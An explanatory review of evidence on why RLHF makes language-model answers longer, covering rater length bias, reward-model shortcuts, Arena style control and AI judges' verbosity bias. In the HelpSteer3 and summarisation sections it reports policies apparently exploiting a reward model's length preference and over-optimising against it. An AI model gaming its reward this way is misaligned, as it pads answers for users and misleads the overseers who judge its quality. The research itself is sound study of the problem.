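# Do people prefer longer AI answers, or do reward models? The evidence on length in RLHF

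## Why answers grew longer under RLHF, and what could explain it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it late, once the model can already predict text and follow simple instructions, to make the answers more helpful. Models tend to write longer answers after RLHF, and researchers disagree about why. People may want the extra material, they may rate answers higher simply for being long, or the steps that turn their judgements into training may add length that nobody asked for.

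### How RLHF works

Training starts from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, which has learned to imitate good example answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which studied summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) then took three steps that later work has largely kept.

First, the team asked contractors to read a post and two summaries of it, then choose the better summary. The two summaries and the choice make up a preference pair, and the team collected about 65,000 of these. In other projects, the raters are crowdworkers, specialists or members of the public who vote.

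Next they trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, gives the number its meaning. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The reward model's predicted chance, P, that a rater will prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, P is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to about 73%, a figure *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives for its own reward model, which scored answers written with the help of a web browser. A two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P for the answer the rater chose. The label records which answer won, but not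 why. If longer answers win more often than not, for whatever reason, length helps to predict the labels, and the reward model can learn to use it.

In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers now call it the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the finished text, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty, so the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

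R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy, πSFT(y|x) is its probability under the SFT model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the SFT model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The second effect matters in practice, as the team found when it optimized harder and harder against an early reward model. Raters liked the summaries better at first, then worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

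Some experiments don't use PPO. In best-of-n sampling, the SFT model generates n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, without any training of the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using a loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. An AI judge is a language model that chooses between two answers in place of a human rater, usually to save money.

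### The first reports of longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by using only posts whose human-written summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their policies still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones, which the researchers attribute to raters preferring longer summaries within that limit. Summaries also grew longer on news articles, which the policies had not been trained on. There the larger SFT model averaged 127 characters per summary, and the policy trained from it averaged 175.

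Answers grew more with general instructions than with summaries. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and the average after PPO was 637. (The paper prints "tokens" beside the second figure, but the models could write at most 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.) Best-of-16 sampling gave 570 without changing the policy, so the reward model's choices alone came close to the PPO result. The team sampled the best-of-n candidates with more randomness than the other answers, which may explain part of the difference.

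In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) report that their policy's answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens when they trained it on the WebGPT preference pairs. They also cite *WebGPT* itself as an early example of answers growing longer, as others often do. That citation is weak evidence, because Nakano and colleagues give no lengths before and after training.

### More words or more information

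An answer can grow in two ways. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the short answer is this:

> Boil the egg for about ten minutes if you want a hard yolk.

A padded version is three times as long and adds nothing:

> Boiling an egg is a simple task, but the timing matters. If you want a hard yolk, boil the egg for about ten minutes. In short, around ten minutes of boiling will give you the hard yolk you want.

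An enriched version has exactly as many words as the padded one:

A hard yolk takes about ten minutes of boiling and a runny one six, timed from when the egg enters boiling water. Cooling the egg in cold water afterwards stops it cooking.

An answer can be longer because it contains more information or because it is padded, and word count alone doesn't show which. A rater who prefers the longer answer to a shorter one may have learned more from it, but if the extra words are only padding, the rater is crediting length.

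Longer answers usually mix new information with repetition. Dubois and colleagues give an example in which the user asks about the five most common causes of stress. The SFT model named work, money, relationships, health and family in a 16-word sentence. The PPO policy wrote a numbered list and explained each item. Its explanations add details the short answer lacked, such as tight deadlines, debt and poor sleep. They also repeat, for item after item, that it can cause stress, which the user's question already assumed.

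Whether an addition is useful also depends on who asked. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks to see the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. The SFT model wrote one sentence, and the PPO policy wrote two, about small repairs to a car. Shen and colleagues count this as a decline, but a user who was unsure what the proverb means might find the addition useful.

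### Four explanations

The most charitable explanation is that raters prefer longer answers because they contain more of what raters want. The 2020 summarization results fit this fairly well. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the post's important information they included), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF policies beat the SFT models on all four, especially coverage, and covering more of a post generally takes more words.

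Raters may instead have a length bias, meaning that they prefer longer answers even when the extra length is of no use to them. Someone in a hurry might take length as a sign of thoroughness. Dubois and colleagues list a preference for longer outputs among their crowdworkers' apparent biases, and they suspect it distorted one result. Their PPO policy, built on a small model, won 55% of human comparisons against a fixed reference model, while ChatGPT won 53%. The gap is within the margin of error, but they had not expected such a small model to match ChatGPT. They think the likely cause is their own prompt, which told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters.

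Raters' written instructions make it hard to tell a preference for useful content from a bias towards length. The summarisation project gave its raters a list of six qualities, with more weight on those near the top, and "concise" came fifth. Nakano and colleagues gave their raters five criteria in descending order of priority. Additional helpful information came third, even if it did not answer the question directly, and the amount of irrelevant information came last, except in extreme cases. A rater who followed either list correctly would often have picked the longer answer.

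A third possibility is that the reward model gives length more weight than raters do. Preference labels are noisy. Pairs of raters in the WebGPT project agreed 73% of the time, and a crowdworker in *AlpacaFarm* matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. A reward model that fails to learn the subtler reasons for a choice can still learn to use length, which is easy to detect. Shen and colleagues hold this view. They scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model and found that the score rose strongly with length, which they say contradicts what people want. But the same pattern would appear if raters preferred longer answers and the reward model learned that preference accurately. Singhal and colleagues intervened at several stages of training and also concluded that reward models were the main source of the lengthening. However, they describe those models as easily influenced by length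 biases in the preference data, so on their account the labels are partly responsible.

The remaining possible explanation is that the training algorithm, PPO or whatever replaces it, might lengthen answers even when the reward does not favour length. Singhal and colleagues complain that earlier papers noticed longer outputs but "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". That criticism does not fit Stiennon and colleagues, who attributed the longer outputs to their raters' preferences. The algorithm also cannot fully explain the increase in *AlpacaFarm*, where best-of-16 roughly doubled the length without PPO.

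### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make different predictions for three kinds of test. The table treats each one as if it were the only cause.

| Explanation | Raters choose between equally good answers | Reward models score the same pairs | Training with length removed from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful content | No lean towards the longer answer | No lean | Answers still grow, where the content needs the room |
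| Rater length bias | Raters lean towards the longer answer | Reward model leans about as much as the raters | Growth shrinks or stops |
| Reward-model shortcut | No lean | Reward model leans towards the longer answer | Growth shrinks or stops |
| Training algorithm | No lean | No lean | Answers still grow, with or without new content |

Comparing raters with reward models on the same pairs of answers is therefore the way to distinguish a rater bias from a reward model shortcut. This comparison can't distinguish useful content from a quirk of the algorithm, because neither explanation involves a preference for length itself. Distinguishing those two requires training a policy without the length incentive and reading what it adds to its answers.

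Both kinds of test have flaws. Two answers of different length are seldom equally good, because a sentence that one rater skips may be the one another needed. Removing length from the reward is easy to overdo, because informative answers tend to be longer. A correction that removes everything correlated with length also removes some of the reward for information, and answers may stop growing for that reason instead.

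More than one explanation can be true at once, so the question is how much each contributes. Shen and colleagues allow for a mixture in their causal diagram. Annotators may prefer longer text when they label the data, and the reward model may then rely on length because it is the easiest feature to learn. A policy trained on that reward would reflect both biases, along with any real improvement in content.

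Optimisation magnifies small preferences, so it is hard to tell from the labels how much of the growth in length came from raters and how much from the reward model. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, an accurate reward model scores it 0.2 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy that maximises the reward with the KL penalty multiplies the SFT model's odds between the two answers by exp(0.2/β). Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 for their final policies, which makes the factor exp(4), or about 55. If the SFT model wrote the long answer half the time, the optimal policy would write it about 98% of the time. Training runs may not reach that optimum, and few pairs are so evenly matched. Still, a slight lean among raters could change the policy a lot even if the reward model matched their preferences perfectly.

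## How often raters chose the longer answer in preference data

Training can turn a slight preference for longer answers in the labels into a large change in the policy, so the size of that preference matters. The simplest way to measure it is to compare the answers' word counts and ignore their content. The length heuristic is the rule that the longer of two answers is preferred, and its accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the label agrees with that rule.

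### What an accuracy of 56% means

Singhal and colleagues report that raters chose the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT preference pairs. Always picking the longer answer therefore matches the raters' choice about six percentage points more often than random guessing, which would match it 50% of the time.

That is a small gain, but WebGPT raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which is 23 points above chance. Picking the answer with more words achieves about a quarter of that 23-point gain.

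Inconsistent labels also lower the measured preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped 25% of their simulated raters' labels to imitate the inconsistency of their crowdworkers. Suppose careful raters would pick the longer answer in 62 pairs out of 100. Flipping a quarter of their labels would lower that to 0.75 × 62 + 0.25 × 38 = 56. Two datasets can therefore give different figures even if their raters have the same tastes.

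The same 56% average could also come from different patterns of preference. Raters might slightly favour the longer answer in every pair. Or, out of 100 pairs, they might choose the longer answer in all of 12 and split evenly on the other 88, which also gives the longer answer 56 wins. The second pattern would appear if raters used length only when they could not otherwise tell two answers apart.

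### Fourteen datasets, not all labelled by people

*Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest count, comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in 14 preference datasets from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The chosen answers were generally longer, and the paper concludes that human labelling favours longer responses.

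That conclusion goes further than the data, because people did not supply all of the labels. Sorting the 14 datasets by where their labels came from gives this:

| Source of the label | Datasets |
|---|---|
| People comparing or rating model answers | WebGPT comparisons, HelpSteer, votes from Chatbot Arena |
| Votes on Reddit comments | Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) |
| A language model or a reward model | Two versions of UltraFeedback, Prometheus 2, ELIX, a set of answers from a small policy |
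| Several datasets pooled together | Preference 700K, PreMix, Combined |
| No rater chose between the two answers | HC3, an edited version of Anthropic's HH data |

Only three of the 14 datasets consist of people's judgements of model answers. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback, so any preference for length there is GPT-4's. HC3 pairs answers from human experts with answers from ChatGPT. The edited Anthropic data replaces the preferred answers with new ones from GPT-4, so any difference in length partly reflects how GPT-4 writes.

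SHP's 385,000 preferences come from people voting on Reddit, but those people were judging comments that others wrote, without rating instructions. Voters may also reward things that a paid rater would not. In describing another dataset, Hu and colleagues note that highly upvoted Reddit answers are often humorous or trolling.

Human raters probably favor longer answers too, since the WebGPT pairs and the HelpSteer ratings both show this pattern. But the 14 datasets aren't 14 independent confirmations that people prefer longer answers. Hu and colleagues call length a surface feature and argue that longer answers are chosen mainly because they contain more information.

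### Public votes by type of request

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues sampled about 5,200 of its single-question conversations, excluding ties, and sorted them by type of request. They then tested which of 29 properties of the answers best predicted the votes.

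Length was one of the properties, and the team measured it by word count. For most of the others, such as clarity, friendliness and richness of information, GPT-4-Turbo rated each answer from 0 to 3. The researchers then fitted a separate regression for each type of request:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Here φ is +1 if A does better on a property, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are level. The weights α are estimated from the data, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For a single property, σ(α) is the chance that an answer wins if it does better on that property and the two answers are level on all the others.

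Length ranked first among the 29 properties in the "communication" category, which covers small talk and value judgements. It ranked second for advice, behind rich information, and second for knowledge questions, behind the absence of severe errors. It was not in the top three for creative writing, daily tasks or unsafe requests.

Voters who want more text for some requests than for others would explain these differences better than a fixed habit of rewarding length would. But ranks are only a rough guide, because length could have the same weight everywhere and still rank lower where other properties matter more.

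Length ranked high even though the regression also included richness of information and formatting. That makes it harder to explain the votes by content alone, but it doesn't rule content out, because a scale from 0 to 3 is coarse. Two answers can both score 3 for information while one contains several more facts, and the effect of those facts would then appear in the regression as an effect of length. Four of the researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of these basic properties and agreed with 93.1% of them, but they used the same scale.

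Voters also hardly penalised minor errors, which longer answers have more room for. Averaged over all types of request, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning, other things being equal. The chance was 52% for an answer with fewer moderate errors and 49% for one with fewer minor errors.

### What raters were told about length

Paid raters, unlike Arena voters, work to written instructions. Three datasets from the chip maker Nvidia show how much these can say about length.

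The first began with a worry about it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, warned that models trained on preference data can learn to favour long, unhelpful responses purely for their length. Their annotators therefore scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the five scales and compared the two datasets:

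| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Average response length in characters | 497 | 1,493 |
| Annotators per response | 1 | at least 3 |

The share of variation that verbosity and helpfulness scores have in common (their correlation squared) fell from about 6.5% to under 0.5%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less.

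That may be right, but much else changed between the two datasets. The responses came from stronger models and were three times as long, so extra length probably added less. The prompts changed from business tasks with long source documents to everyday chat. The team also clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and discarded about half of all annotations. Cleaner labels would normally strengthen a correlation, so they cannot explain the fall.

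Neither correlation can be converted into an accuracy for the length heuristic. The heuristic compares two answers to the same question, but both correlations pool responses to every prompt, so they also reflect differences between answers to different questions.

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair came from different models. Under the guidelines, verbosity should in most cases have no direct effect on the ranking. Annotators were to mark down irrelevant detail as a fault of clarity and missing information as a fault of completeness. If two answers were tied, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one, although another passage in the guidelines only allows a preference based on length in that case.

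The preferred answers were longer all the same:

| Type of task | Preferred answers (characters) | Other answers (characters) | Difference in length | Difference in bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | +8.7% | +52% |
| Science and mathematics | 1,785 | 1,614 | +10.6% | +43% |
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | +19.4% | +65% |
| Multilingual | 1,130 | 1,091 | +3.6% | +77% |

These are differences between averages, so they don't show how often the longer answer won. A minority of very long winning answers could produce them.

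The instructions may account for part of the gap. Annotators were told to favour relevant additional explanations and helpful formatting such as lists and tables, which make answers longer. For code, where the gap was largest, they also had to check that the answer contained enough comments. Many annotators had length in mind, as 31% of their written reasons contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough", and 38% did in the code subset. These words include praise for short answers as well as long ones, so the percentages don't show which length annotators preferred.

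Differences of this size can matter a great deal after training. Wang and colleagues used the labels to build two reward models and trained the same language model against each. The average answer to MT-Bench's test questions grew from 1,828 to 6,920 characters with the reward model built from general, science and code pairs, but only to 1,830 with the multilingual one. The researchers suspect that the model with the longer answers exploited a preference for length in its reward model's labels. Its answers were far longer than those the reward model had learned from. However, it was also trained for 430 steps and the other for 90, at different learning rates.

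Wang and colleagues also defend the longer answers. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text, the first policy added an explanation of the notation, advice on playing the tune and tips on composing. They think these additions help beginners most. Other users can skip what they don't need. They also think many of the general annotators may have been beginners on such topics, since the project did not select them for expertise. If so, the annotators were crediting content that was useful to them, and the policy then supplied it to people who may not have wanted it.

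### What else differs between a long answer and a short one

Raters compared answers as models wrote them, with no control for length. A longer answer usually also differs in other ways, such as completeness, which the HelpSteer3 guidelines put near the top of their list.

Another is the model that wrote it. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both pair answers from different sources, and the models behind HelpSteer3 range from 2 billion parameters to several hundred billion. Suppose that the stronger of two models wins 70% of pairs because it is more accurate, and that its answer happens to be the longer one in 65% of pairs. If raters ignore length entirely and the two facts are unrelated, the longer answer still wins

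0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.56

or 56% of the time. The heuristic would then have almost the same accuracy as on the WebGPT pairs, without any length bias.

Dubois and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing both answers in each pair from the same SFT model. The two answers can still differ in content, because one can be more complete than the other.

Formatting is harder to separate from length. The HelpSteer3 annotators saw rendered headings, bold type and lists, and the answers they preferred had more of all three. In the general subset, preferred answers averaged 5.6 list items and rejected answers 4.9. A list often makes an answer longer, so a rater who likes lists will often choose the longer answer. But the two preferences can vary separately, since the multilingual pairs had the smallest difference in length and the largest in bold type.

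These other differences can mask a length bias or create the appearance of one. If the longer answers in a dataset contain more mistakes, raters may mark them down for the mistakes and up for the length, and the two effects will partly cancel. The weak correlation in HelpSteer2 could therefore mean that annotators ignored length, or that they preferred longer answers but found more mistakes in them.

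## Human votes with length statistically held constant

How often raters choose the longer answer depends on length and on everything that comes with it, including which model wrote the answer. Researchers can partly separate these effects with a regression that predicts each vote from the models' identities and the difference in length. They then use the regression to estimate how people would have voted if the answers had been equally long.

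### RLHF summaries at equal length

Stiennon and colleagues needed such an estimate because their policies had learned to write longer summaries, and length alone might have won over the raters. They fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices with two inputs: which policies wrote the two summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In outline:

log-odds(A preferred to B) = θA − θB + λ · log(length of A / length of B)

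Each θ measures how well a policy does apart from length, and λ measures how strongly raters' choices lean towards the longer summary. When the two lengths are equal, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the last term disappears.

Raters preferred the larger RLHF policy's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time. Controlling for length lowers that estimate to about 65%, so length explained about a quarter of the policy's lead over an even split. It explained about a third of the policy's lead over the SFT model. When the team compared the two models' summaries at each length, the RLHF policy did better throughout the range.

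Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than length. The third associated with length could reflect bias or extra coverage of the post.

The same team had raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7, then estimated how much the score rose with each additional 100 characters.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average score | Score gained per 100 characters |
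|---|---|---|---|
| Larger SFT model | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Larger RLHF policy | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Human-written reference | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

If raters rewarded length itself, an extra 100 characters should help about equally whoever wrote the summary. The estimated gain was more than twice as large for the RLHF policy as for the SFT model, and six times as large as for the human authors. Extra text may help short summaries more, which would explain the low figure for the human authors but not the one for the SFT model, whose summaries were the shortest of all. These estimates are rough. The paper gives no margins of error, and the RLHF policy's summaries typically varied by only about 30 characters, so a gain per 100 is an extrapolation.

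In the last row of the table, raters preferred the article's opening sentences to human-written summaries, which surprised the researchers. Correcting for length lowered the opening sentences' score from 6.23 to 5.68, which attributes 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap to length. The team then read a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher, and excluding them would have raised the human summaries' relative score by about 0.5 points. Of those 20 human summaries, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 contained information not found there. Much of what the regression attributed to length may therefore have been the raters' response to missing or unsupported content.

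### Chatbot Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to its visitors' votes, which gives each model a strength β. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added a correction called style control, which it explained in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* The new formula is

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ is the difference in length, and the other three are the differences in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the β and γ values together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

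The length term starts from (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two answers' lengths in tokens. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens this gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens it gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but doubling an answer counts about 17 times as much as making it 4% longer. (Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which applies a similar correction to an AI judge's choices, scales the difference in another way.)

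Length turned out to be the dominant style factor:

| What the regression controls for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Preferred answers in the HelpSteer3 data were both longer and more heavily formatted, which makes it hard to tell which quality people preferred. The Arena votes help separate the two. Adding formatting to the regression barely lowers the coefficient for length, but adding length cuts the coefficient for lists by more than two thirds. Much of the voters' apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

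Some models changed places considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and only moved from fourth to third on hard prompts. Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. A small coefficient can still move a model a long way if its formatting is far from average. The formatting-only regression also captures some of the effect of length, as the figures for lists show.

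### What the length coefficient is worth in votes

Arena repeated the analysis in April 2025 to see whether cheerful answers also gained votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer to the controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted tone into five categories from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length was 0.2381. The next largest in magnitude was −0.0428, for a negative tone, and none of the formatting coefficients exceeded 0.03. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

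Turning 0.2381 into a win rate requires the scale of the length term, and LMSYS published only part of it. Its formula puts the word "normalize" in front of the ratio without defining it. There are two plausible readings:

- If the ratio went into the regression unchanged, an answer twice as long as its rival would gain 0.2381 × 0.33, or about 0.08, and would win 52% of votes between otherwise equal models. Since the ratio can't exceed 1, even an enormously long answer would win no more than 56%.
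- If LMSYS divided the ratio by its standard deviation, 56% would be the win rate of an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival. The win rate for a doubled answer would then depend on that standard deviation, which the post does not give.

The second reading is more likely, because LMSYS says style coefficients need to be properly normalised before they can be compared. Optimisation can turn a preference as slight as 56% into a large change in the policy.

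The April 2025 coefficient also seems to be the latest that Arena has released. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for July 2025 to October 2026 contains no newer figure for length, though it records other changes to the method. In August 2025 the team went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for its leaderboard of search-assisted models, after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began including votes from conversations already under way and added two corrections for them, one for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left and one for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns.

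### Votes from people in the middle of a conversation

Votes from a separate leaderboard can help show whether the pattern is peculiar to Arena's visitors. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) analyses votes from the company's own chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers to the latest message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from a rival, with the models' names hidden. Most users are casual voters, and about 60% had taken part in three comparisons or fewer.

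Before any correction, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures don't add up to 100% because users could also declare a tie. Assuming that an answer's side of the screen doesn't affect votes, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner (67 out of 87). That is much higher than 56%, but 2,000 tokens is an extreme difference, and the models that write so much more may also be better.

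Scale AI then fitted a regression like Arena's, with terms for length, formatting and loading time. The length term uses the difference in tokens between the two answers, so 520 tokens against 500 counts the same as 40 against 20. Users still preferred longer answers and richer formatting after the correction, but the company doesn't publish the coefficients. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while Claude Opus 4 rose from sixth to third.

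The Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and Scale AI concludes that their original ranks were partly due to "a user bias for longer responses". The drop would be just as likely if those answers contained more of what users wanted.

In Scale AI's regression, users apparently preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of more thorough thinking, but it also allows that an unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible. The coefficient for length comes from the same regression and could also reflect an unmeasured difference, so it should not be read too literally.

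### Voters who want different amounts of text

Arena and Scale AI both estimate one length coefficient for all voters. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary draft, lets it differ from person to person. He applied a method that economists use to study demand for competing products to Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. The value that user i gets from an answer to prompt p is, in simplified form,

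value = (quality of the model) + (taste of user i for each feature on prompt p) × (amount of that feature) + chance

The features include length, lists, tables, tone and reading difficulty. A voter's taste for each feature is an average that depends on the prompt, plus a personal deviation that follows a bell curve. The estimation finds the averages and the width of the curve that best fit the votes.

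The average taste for length was 0.694, with a standard deviation of 1.098 across users. Caoui divided length by its standard deviation, which was about 1,200 tokens in his data. If two answers were otherwise equal but one was 1,200 tokens longer, a user with average tastes would choose the longer one about 67% of the time. But tastes vary widely, and if they follow a bell curve, as Caoui assumes, about 26% of users would lean towards the shorter answer to a typical prompt.

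On average, voters preferred longer answers for every kind of request. Length raised an answer's chance of winning most in writing, casual conversation, information-seeking and practical guidance, and less in mathematics and coding. This partly conflicts with the earlier regression by Li, Zhou and colleagues, in which length wasn't among the three best predictors for creative writing, but the two studies define their categories differently.

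Caoui's estimate changes a great deal depending on what the model allows to vary. If everyone is assumed to have the same tastes, the coefficient for length is only 0.086, about an eighth of the later figure. The data also contain few repeated votes from identifiable users, so the estimated spread of tastes depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The two periods together contain about 242,000 comparisons from about 165,000 users or sessions, or roughly 1.5 each, and the 2025 data identify people only within a single session. Most voters plausibly lean towards length while a sizeable minority leans the other way, but the 26% shouldn't be taken as a count of people.

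### Useful content that takes words

These regressions solve one of the problems with raw counts. If the stronger model also tends to write more, the term for the model's identity accounts for its general strength, so the length coefficient doesn't include it. But each model's answers still vary in length from prompt to prompt, and its longer answers may be its more complete ones.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that the quality of an answer may be an unmeasured cause of both its length and its votes. Its example is a reasoning question, where an answer that sets out the steps is longer and may also be better. Caoui similarly thinks his own estimate reflects a preference for completeness as well as verbosity. He counts length as style in his main calculation of how much users gained from newer models, but as part of the models' intelligence in a robustness check.

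In a hypothetical set of 100 votes between equally capable models, one answer in each pair is twice as long as the other. In 40 pairs, the extra text contains a fact the voter wanted, and the longer answer wins 30 of them. In the other 60, the extra text is padding that voters ignore, and each side wins 30. The longer answer therefore wins 60 of the 100 votes, and the regression gives length a positive coefficient, although no voter cared about length. Style control would then remove that advantage from every model that writes long answers, including one whose extra text is always informative.

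Using one length coefficient for all models also assumes that an extra sentence adds the same value whoever writes it. The news summaries suggest otherwise, since the RLHF policy gained far more from additional text than the human writers did. A common correction therefore penalizes models too much if they use extra length well and too little if they pad.

The length coefficients still help explain why RLHF produces longer answers, because they describe people's votes on finished answers rather than a reward model's scores. Any preference for longer answers in these votes must come from the voters, not from a reward-model shortcut or the training algorithm. The voters may have wanted what the longer answers contained or credited length itself, and regression can't separate these explanations unless researchers also measure the content well.

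### The trials Arena proposed

A randomised trial would avoid part of the problem, because chance rather than the model would decide which voters saw a longer answer. In the 2024 post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, LMSYS said it was looking forward to running such trials on length and formatting. Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational in April 2025. The copy of the post on Arena's current website still lists the trials as future work, and Arena mentions none in its changelog up to October 2026. The team may have run them without publishing the results.

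## Length-controlled win rates and the AI judge's preference for length

Researchers testing a new training method usually have a strong language model compare the new model's answers with those of a fixed reference model, rather than wait for Arena's visitors to vote. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, reports results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo picks the winner. AlpacaEval's developers paid crowdworkers $300 per 1,000 comparisons, which took about ten hours of work. GPT-4 did the same job for under $14 in 24 minutes.

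If AI judges reward length more than people do, many published gains from preference training are overstated, and developers who used these scores to choose between models will have favoured the wordier ones. Some developers also use AI judges to label training data, so the trained model learns the judges' preferences directly.

### People and judges on the same answers

AlpacaEval's developers collected four human judgements on each of about 650 pairs of answers, then ran several AI judges on the same pairs. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, people preferred the longer one 64% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 60%, 65%, 68% or 74% of the time, depending on the judging set-up, and Llama 3 70B chose it 79% of the time.

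The first version of AlpacaEval used the judge that picked the longer answer 68% of the time, only slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. AlpacaEval's developers had changed an earlier prompt to weaken the preference for longer outputs, and they advise against judges that pick the longer answer more than about 70% of the time. They also tried a rule that always picks the longer answer. It matched the crowdworkers' majority choice on 62% of pairs, not far below the 66% for a single crowdworker.

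Two judges can favour length equally often and still disagree about which long answers deserve to win. Saito and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, looked for such disagreement in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which contains pairs of conversations with a human label for the more helpful one. GPT-4 usually agreed with the label when the person had chosen the longer conversation, and much less often when the person had chosen the shorter. Their bias score is the difference between the two error rates:

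bias = P(judge disagrees, given that the person chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees, given that the person chose the longer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, where zero would mean equal accuracy on both groups.

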